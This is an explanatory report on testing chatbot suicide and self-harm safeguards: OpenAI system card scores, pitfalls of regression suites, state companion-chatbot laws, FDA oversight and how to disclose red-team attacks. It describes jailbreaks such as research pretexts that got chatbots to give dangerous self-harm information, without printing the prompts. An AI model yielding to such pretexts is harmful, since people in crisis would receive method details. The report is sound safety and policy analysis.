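OpenAI's recent results show a threshold decision in practice. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) is a system card, the safety report that a developer publishes with a model, for an update to ChatGPT on 6 August. It gives the share of safe replies on several self-harm tests:

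| Self-harm test | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant, May | GPT-5.5 Instant, June | GPT-5.6 Sol, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult prompts | 84.6% | 84.4% | 87.5% | 93.7% | 93.4% |
| Simulated users | 81.6% | 83.9% | 85.2% | 96.7% | 90.1% |
| Prompts with images | 87.1% | 86.8% | 89.4% | 93.8% | 92.3% |
| Under-18 standards | Not given | 95.8% | 98.2% | 97.7% | 98.7% |

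On the simulated-user test, unsafe replies rose from 3.3% in June to 9.9% in August. The increase was statistically significant and appeared only in long conversations, so a team that had stored only single prompts would have missed it.

OpenAI released the model anyway. It reported that online experiments had shown no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm, and promised to keep monitoring and to investigate why the two kinds of evidence conflicted. Sol was still safer on this test than the May version, which supports the decision to release it.

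The online evidence could be strong. Detecting a rise in failures from 1% to 2% would require about 2,300 at-risk users in each group. If 0.15% of users show explicit signs of risk, each group would need about 1.5 million users, which is feasible for ChatGPT. But OpenAI doesn't give the size of the experiment or explain how it identified undesirable replies. If it relied on automated detection, it could have missed the same subtle conversations that caused problems in the simulated test. The release may have been justified, but the card doesn't provide enough evidence to judge.

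OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the simulated-user self-harm test. Sol had fallen below the June level, so Astra may not have returned to it. Astra also improved significantly on conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals the user's intent.

These company figures are incomplete. OpenAI runs most of the tests without the product's other safeguards, so they don't measure banners or alerts. The August card gives no sample sizes for the self-harm tests and doesn't report false alarms on self-harm. Its measure counts replies that break no safety policy, so a curt refusal would probably pass. The simulated-user score counts messages, so it doesn't show how many conversations contained a dangerous message. The Astra card plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate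 ones, but across safety topics in general rather than for self-harm specifically.

Anthropic's scores in the first section, 56% for Opus 4.1 and 86% for Opus 4.5, reflect the quality of support as well as the absence of harm. But the comparison is now a year old and leaves out the app's system prompt. Anthropic and OpenAI chose different cases and standards, so Anthropic's 86% can't sensibly be ranked against OpenAI's 90.1%. Transluce's comparison is fairer because it ran the same simulated users on every developer's models.

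A failure can also return through a different kind of input, so stored cases need to run in every form the product accepts. GPT-5.1 Thinking scored 95.8% on text prompts about self-harm intent in late 2025, almost the same as its predecessor's 95.9%, according to OpenAI's system card. But OpenAI also reported that the model did worse than its predecessor on self-harm prompts that included images.

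### When the test changes instead of the product

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compared the August and October versions of GPT-5. The share of safe replies on self-harm intent rose from 87.4% to 93.3%. But when OpenAI scored the same two versions again for the GPT-5.1 card, both got 89.3%. On other mental health conversations, the share rose in both comparisons, from 27.3% to 92.6% in the first and from 25.1% to 94.4% in the second.

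OpenAI has since warned that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, so scores from different cards generally aren't comparable. Any of these changes, or random variation, could have erased the gain on self-harm intent. A shift of a few points in the test can hide a small improvement or make one appear where there is none.

A team can detect changes in an LLM judge by keeping a fixed set of old replies and having the judge grade them again at each release. The replies haven't changed, so any shift in their average score beyond the judge's usual variation comes from the judge or its instructions. Without this check, a chatbot could appear to improve when only the judge has changed. For example, if a chatbot still gives harmful replies in 4% of conversations, but an updated judge catches 75% of them where the old one caught them all, the reported rate falls to 3%.

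The test's set-up can also be wrong. In September 2026, OpenAI revised Astra's results on a general health benchmark after finding a misconfiguration. Storing the settings with each result makes such mistakes easier to trace.

Choosing test cases because they failed once can make a chatbot appear to improve, even when the judge and the settings stay the same. If 1,000 cases each have a 10% chance of failure, one run will produce about 100 failures. If the team saves those 100 cases as a regression suite and runs them again on the unchanged product, only about ten will fail. A developer who had made a useless fix between the two runs could report a 90% reduction in failures. The remedy is to rerun the old version on the saved cases and use that result as the baseline.

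This selection effect also makes models harder to compare. OpenAI notes that GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol do worse than Astra on OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks partly because attackers designed the prompts to defeat earlier models.

### Saturated and leaked tests

OpenAI's standard safety tests had become relatively saturated, so it built the difficult prompts in its system cards from real conversations in which its existing models weren't yet giving ideal replies. For Astra, it also dropped two older tests of resistance to malicious instructions hidden in outside content, because recent models nearly always passed. A company can reasonably stop publishing such scores, but it should keep running a saturated self-harm test privately.

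A different problem is leakage, where test cases end up in the model's training data. This can happen by accident when a developer collects text from the internet that includes published prompts. Cases can also leak inside a company if one team trains a model on last year's failures while another still uses them as a test. The model may then pass the stored wording and fail a fresh paraphrase, like the keyword list in the worked example. A much higher pass rate on old cases than on new variants of them is a good warning sign.

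OpenAI guarded against this with Astra by having an attacker model not used to generate the training data write half of the fixed jailbreak prompts. It also reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods as regression tests. The multi-turn version used attackers that could adapt to the model's replies and were also separate from those used in training. Comparing the familiar attackers with the held-out ones is the same check as comparing a repair set with held-out wording. The fixed prompts cover biology, violence and cybersecurity, so self-harm needs a similar split. Clinicians should preferably write some of the held-out cases, since an attacker model trained to break rules may not sound much like someone who has lost their job.

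### After the release

The last step is to check whether the repaired failure appears in real use. For the lost-job example, the team could search for conversations where users describe themselves as a burden and check whether the chatbot asked about suicide. The search needs to use more than the classifier under repair, or it will overlook the messages that classifier still misses. A small random sample of unflagged conversations helps, although the Ash audit shows that such a sample is likely to contain few at-risk conversations.

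The team should also check whether the fix causes harm. A rise in crisis banners might mean that the classifier now catches more people at risk, or that it now interrupts people who are complaining about money. Reading a sample of the new alarms will usually show which. False alarms become harmless counterparts to the risky test messages, and any missed disclosures become new findings. Before either enters the suite, someone should remove identifying details and rewrite the message, because a person in distress wrote the original to get help.

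## Who must test, and how much should they publish?

California and New York require operators of companion chatbots to respond when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, but neither state yet requires them to test whether the response works. A newer California law will require some testing from July 2027, though it lets each company decide how hard the tests should be.

The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) sets out New York's duty, and the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) contains California's original law, SB 243. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's newer law, SB 1119 or "Adam's Law", on 10 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) contains its full text.

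| | New York | California SB 243 | California SB 1119 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 5 November 2025 | January 2026 | Main duties from 1 July 2027 |
| Users protected | All | All | Under 18 |
| Crisis duty | "Reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal ideation or self-harm, and a referral to a crisis service | A protocol to prevent suicide and self-harm content, and a referral to a crisis service | A crisis protocol and, for an imminent threat, a parental alert or a direct link to a helpline |
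| Required testing | None | None | Risk assessment before release; independent audits of large operators |
| Adversarial tests or pass mark | None | None | None |

The dates for the first two laws come from Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) and Carpenter Wellington's *New State AI Companion Chatbot Laws Impose Safety Standards*. New York's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations, under the New York State Senate's *Enforcement* section. In California, people injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

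SB 243 covers chatbots that give human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. A general-purpose chatbot with memory seems to fit the definition, but its maker could dispute that. McQue (2026) reported in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that tech companies were trying to shape state rules to exempt some of their key products.

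Both laws apply when a user "expresses" suicidal ideation, but neither defines "expresses." An operator that only checks messages against a word list could still claim to have a protocol, even though the list would miss the first section's message about the lost job. In New York, a court might have to decide whether using a word list was a reasonable effort. Published red-team results could make that harder to argue by making the list's weakness well known.

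From 1 July 2027, SB 243 also requires operators to tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many crisis referrals they issued and what protocols they use. The office will post the data online. The number of referrals is a poor measure of safety. If a chatbot had 10,000 conversations with people at risk and gave a referral in all of them and in no others, its operator would report 10,000 referrals. The operator would report the same number if the chatbot missed half of those conversations and raised 5,000 false alarms.

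An earlier version of SB 243 would have required regular third-party audits with a public summary, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The final law requires neither. It requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" but does not define them.

Ten other states have passed similar laws. Hawaii's is already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found that all twelve laws require a protocol for detecting suicidal ideation or self-harm and referring the user to help. Tobey and colleagues identify four principles in the laws, and testing isn't among them. Oregon comes closest to a clinical standard. If a user there keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources, the provider must use "clinical best practices and expertise"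 to decide what the chatbot does next.

Connecticut bans companies from offering minors a companion bot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the bot is capable of certain harmful interactions. Companies therefore have a good reason to red-team their bots to find out what the bots can do. They may also have a reason not to publish the results, because a failed test is evidence that the harm was foreseeable.

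### What Adam's Law adds

Before releasing a new or substantially modified companion chatbot to children in California, an operator will have to document a risk assessment. The assessment must summarise the results of "any evaluation" of each harm the law covers, including reasonably foreseeable physical harm and severe psychological harm. The operator must also cite the public benchmarks it consulted and describe its other evaluations. If it relied only on public benchmarks, it must justify that choice. This rule is sensible because many models now get nearly full marks on published scripts.

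An operator could still meet these requirements by testing with easy prompts. It must take measures that "reasonably mitigate" the risks it finds, but no test score would block a release, and it doesn't have to publish the assessment. Only public prosecutors can enforce the duty to assess risk, although a child harmed by a missing crisis protocol can sue.

Some of the law's other rules reduce risk without requiring anyone to measure it. For example, default settings must limit a child's continuous session to one hour, which should prevent some of the failures that appear in long conversations.

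Large operators also need an independent audit by 1 January 2029, or before their first public release if that is later, and then every two years. They need an extra audit before releasing a substantial modification if their own risk assessment shows that it increases the risk to children. A company with weak tests may therefore face fewer extra audits than one that looks hard for failures.

The auditor reports on whether the operator has adopted and followed policies that comply with the law, and documents the testing of its protections. The law gives auditors access to "all documentation reasonably necessary" for this work. It doesn't expressly allow them to run their own tests or read a sample of conversations, so an audit could confirm that a company followed its test plan without showing that the plan was any good.

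The public will get only a high-level summary of the audit. The attorney general will get a somewhat fuller one and can request the whole report for cause, but must keep it confidential. Earlier versions of the bill, summarised by CalMatters (2026), would have sent every audit report to the attorney general and required an annual public report on them from 2028, but legislators dropped both requirements.

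Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from the audits until 2032, though not from the risk assessment. The exemption probably covers many companion apps, the kind of product that did worst in Liao and colleagues' tests.

### The FDA and chatbots as medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether to regulate a mental health product as a medical device mainly by what its maker intends it to do. For an advisory meeting on 6 November 2025, it defined digital mental health devices as products intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a psychiatric condition (FDA, *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee*, 2025). A chatbot sold as a treatment for depression would fit that definition, but a general-purpose chatbot that people use for the same purpose probably wouldn't. The FDA also chooses not to enforce its device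 requirements for some low-risk functions.

The committee discussed a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with major depression and wanted clinical trials that analyzed false negatives and adverse events, followed by monitoring after release. The FDA had also asked whether benchmarks or model-based evaluation could help demonstrate benefits and risks. The summary records no direct answer, so it is unclear how much weight the agency would give to a test like VERA-MH.

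On 18 August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments. The paper creates no duties. Its framework considers how independently a device acts and how serious an incorrect output would be, according to *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026). A chatbot treating a suicidal patient without a clinician would presumably rank high on both. Hundreds of comments had arrived by November, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026).

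*Is AI therapy FDA-approved?* (Moen, 2026), a page on an app maker's website, reports that the FDA's list of 1,614 authorised AI-enabled devices included no generative-AI product for a mental health condition as of 29 September 2026. Adam's Law requires reasonable measures to stop companion chatbots from trying to diagnose or treat children, unless the FDA regulates the chatbot as a device for that purpose. For now, that exception therefore seems to cover no generative chatbot for mental health.

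### What companies let outsiders see

Companies' voluntary commitments go further than most of these laws, but companies can change their commitments at will. In early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz found public policies on suicide and self-harm at five of the six developers they surveyed, all except DeepSeek. The policies were less consistent about how the companies detect risk and judge success. Some safeguards are also optional. For example, Meta provides a safety classifier to developers who build on its Llama models, but they can leave it off.

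Developers publish some scores, as in OpenAI's system cards, but outsiders can't run the internal tests behind them. Most independent testers of suicide and self-harm safeguards use the same app or programming interface as any customer. Transluce had somewhat more access because OpenAI and Anthropic gave it anonymised patterns from real chats. SecureBio had much better access for its biosecurity tests, which covered an unreleased OpenAI model with some safeguards switched off. Similar access would let self-harm testers find a weak model behind a strong filter before release.

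Limited access also leaves disputes unresolved. Common Sense Media and OpenAI disagreed about why parental alerts hadn't arrived. Anyone with access to the company's logs could probably have settled the question in a day.

In March 2026, more than 50 people attended a Partnership on AI workshop at OpenAI's New York offices. They came from AI companies, mental health organisations and other groups, and included people with lived experience of suicide and self-harm. Saltz and Leibowicz report that participants broadly agreed it isn't enough for companies to measure their own systems against their own rubrics. Participants also suggested that a trusted third party could hold sensitive conversations and make them available to researchers. This would let outsiders audit other products the way Ash was audited. It would also put many people's most private conversations in one place, so users should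 be able to refuse to have theirs included.

### When nobody replies

Before publishing their 2025 paper, Schoene and Canca notified the four companies whose chatbots had failed: OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and Anthropic. After several attempts, they had received only automated acknowledgements, and no company had followed up by the end of July, according to Northeastern University (2025). Northeastern Global News reports that they again tried repeatedly to contact the companies for their 2026 study of other mental health conditions and received no response.

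Schoene and Canca left the prompts for their strongest attacks out of the 2025 paper and described the general approach instead. Researchers can request full transcripts if they have approval from an institutional review board, a committee that checks whether research is ethical. Schoene and Canca hope to publish the full version once the companies have fixed the failures.

Security researchers who find a flaw often give the company a deadline, commonly 90 days, and publish the details if it does nothing. Threatening to publish a prompt that bypasses a chatbot's self-harm safeguards is much harder to justify, because a person in crisis might use the prompt. A tester can still put pressure on a company by publicising the failure and the company's lack of reply, which is roughly what Schoene and Canca did.

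Adam's Law should at least give testers somewhere to send their findings. From July 2027, operators that allow child users must provide a public way for third parties to report child-safety incidents. The attorney general must set up a separate complaints system by 1 January 2028. But the law doesn't require operators to reply to reports, and it is unclear whether a chatbot's failure in a test with an invented child user would count as an incident.

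### Reporting guidelines and research papers

Suicide-prevention organisations wrote their reporting guidelines mainly for journalists. The guidelines advise against describing methods or sensationalising a death, and encourage writers to tell readers where to find help. They draw on evidence that suicides can rise after prominent news coverage of a suicide, particularly a celebrity's. Schoene and Canca cite guidelines from the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention as a reason for withholding prompts.

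The advice about methods is the easiest part for a research paper to apply. Readers don't need to see a chatbot's dangerous answer if the paper states that a qualified reviewer judged it dangerous. The prompt is harder to leave out because it is the main evidence for the finding, but publishing it also gives readers a way to get the answer. Content warnings help people avoid such material, but they don't protect someone who is looking for it.

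There seems to be no direct evidence on whether people at risk use attacks from research papers, and the indirect evidence is mixed. The writer Django Ellenhorn came up with a research pretext on his own while suicidal, so publishing an equally simple pretext may add little risk. The dangerous information is also available elsewhere, but Schoene and Canca point out that a chatbot can make it easier to understand and tailor it to the person asking.

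Publishing an attack that took researchers many attempts to refine is more worrying than publishing an obvious pretext, because it spares a person in crisis the time needed to work out the attack, and that delay might have protected them.

### Four ways to release a test

**Full release** lets anyone check a finding, and lets developers the researchers never contacted fix the same weakness. Stamatis and colleagues could rerun Schoene and Canca's scripts because they were public. Full release works especially well for a test like VERA-MH, whose personas describe people in distress rather than ways to extract dangerous information. Releasing attack prompts is risky even after the companies have fixed their products, because people can keep running old copies of open models on their own computers without the fix.

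**Access on request** gives other researchers the exact material they need to repeat a study without publishing it to everyone. It is probably the best option for strong attacks. However, Schoene and Canca's ethics-approval rule would probably exclude most journalists, campaign groups and small developers, even though groups like Common Sense Media have run some of the most informative tests of finished products. Review by an independent clinician could be an alternative for them.

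A benchmark can keep half of its test cases private, as DistressBench does. The public half shows everyone what kind of cases the test contains, while developers can't train on the private half. This protects the test more than it protects readers, so the public half should contain only cases that are safe to print. The private half also isn't completely secret, because testing a model on a company's servers means sending the company the private messages.

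**Publishing only categories and rates** tells the public which products fail and how often, without giving a person at risk anything to copy. It fits the reporting guidelines best, but readers have to trust the tester because they can't check whether the prompts were reasonable or whether a better score came from an easier test. Publishing the scoring criteria and the number of runs would help, as would having an independent group hold the prompts and confirm the result.

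A single test can use more than one of these options. Test cases that check whether a chatbot notices distress and offers support can usually be public. For attacks that extract dangerous information, developers should get the full details, vetted testers should get access on request, and the public should be told only the type of weakness and the failure rate.

Because Schoene and Canca withheld their strongest prompts, Stamatis and colleagues' replication doesn't show whether those attacks still work. Schoene and Canca could rerun them on current models and publish only the success rates. Their 2026 study provides some evidence, since most models withstood repeated attempts to get round their suicide and self-harm safeguards, but Northeastern Global News doesn't specify whether the attempts included the prompts withheld in 2025.
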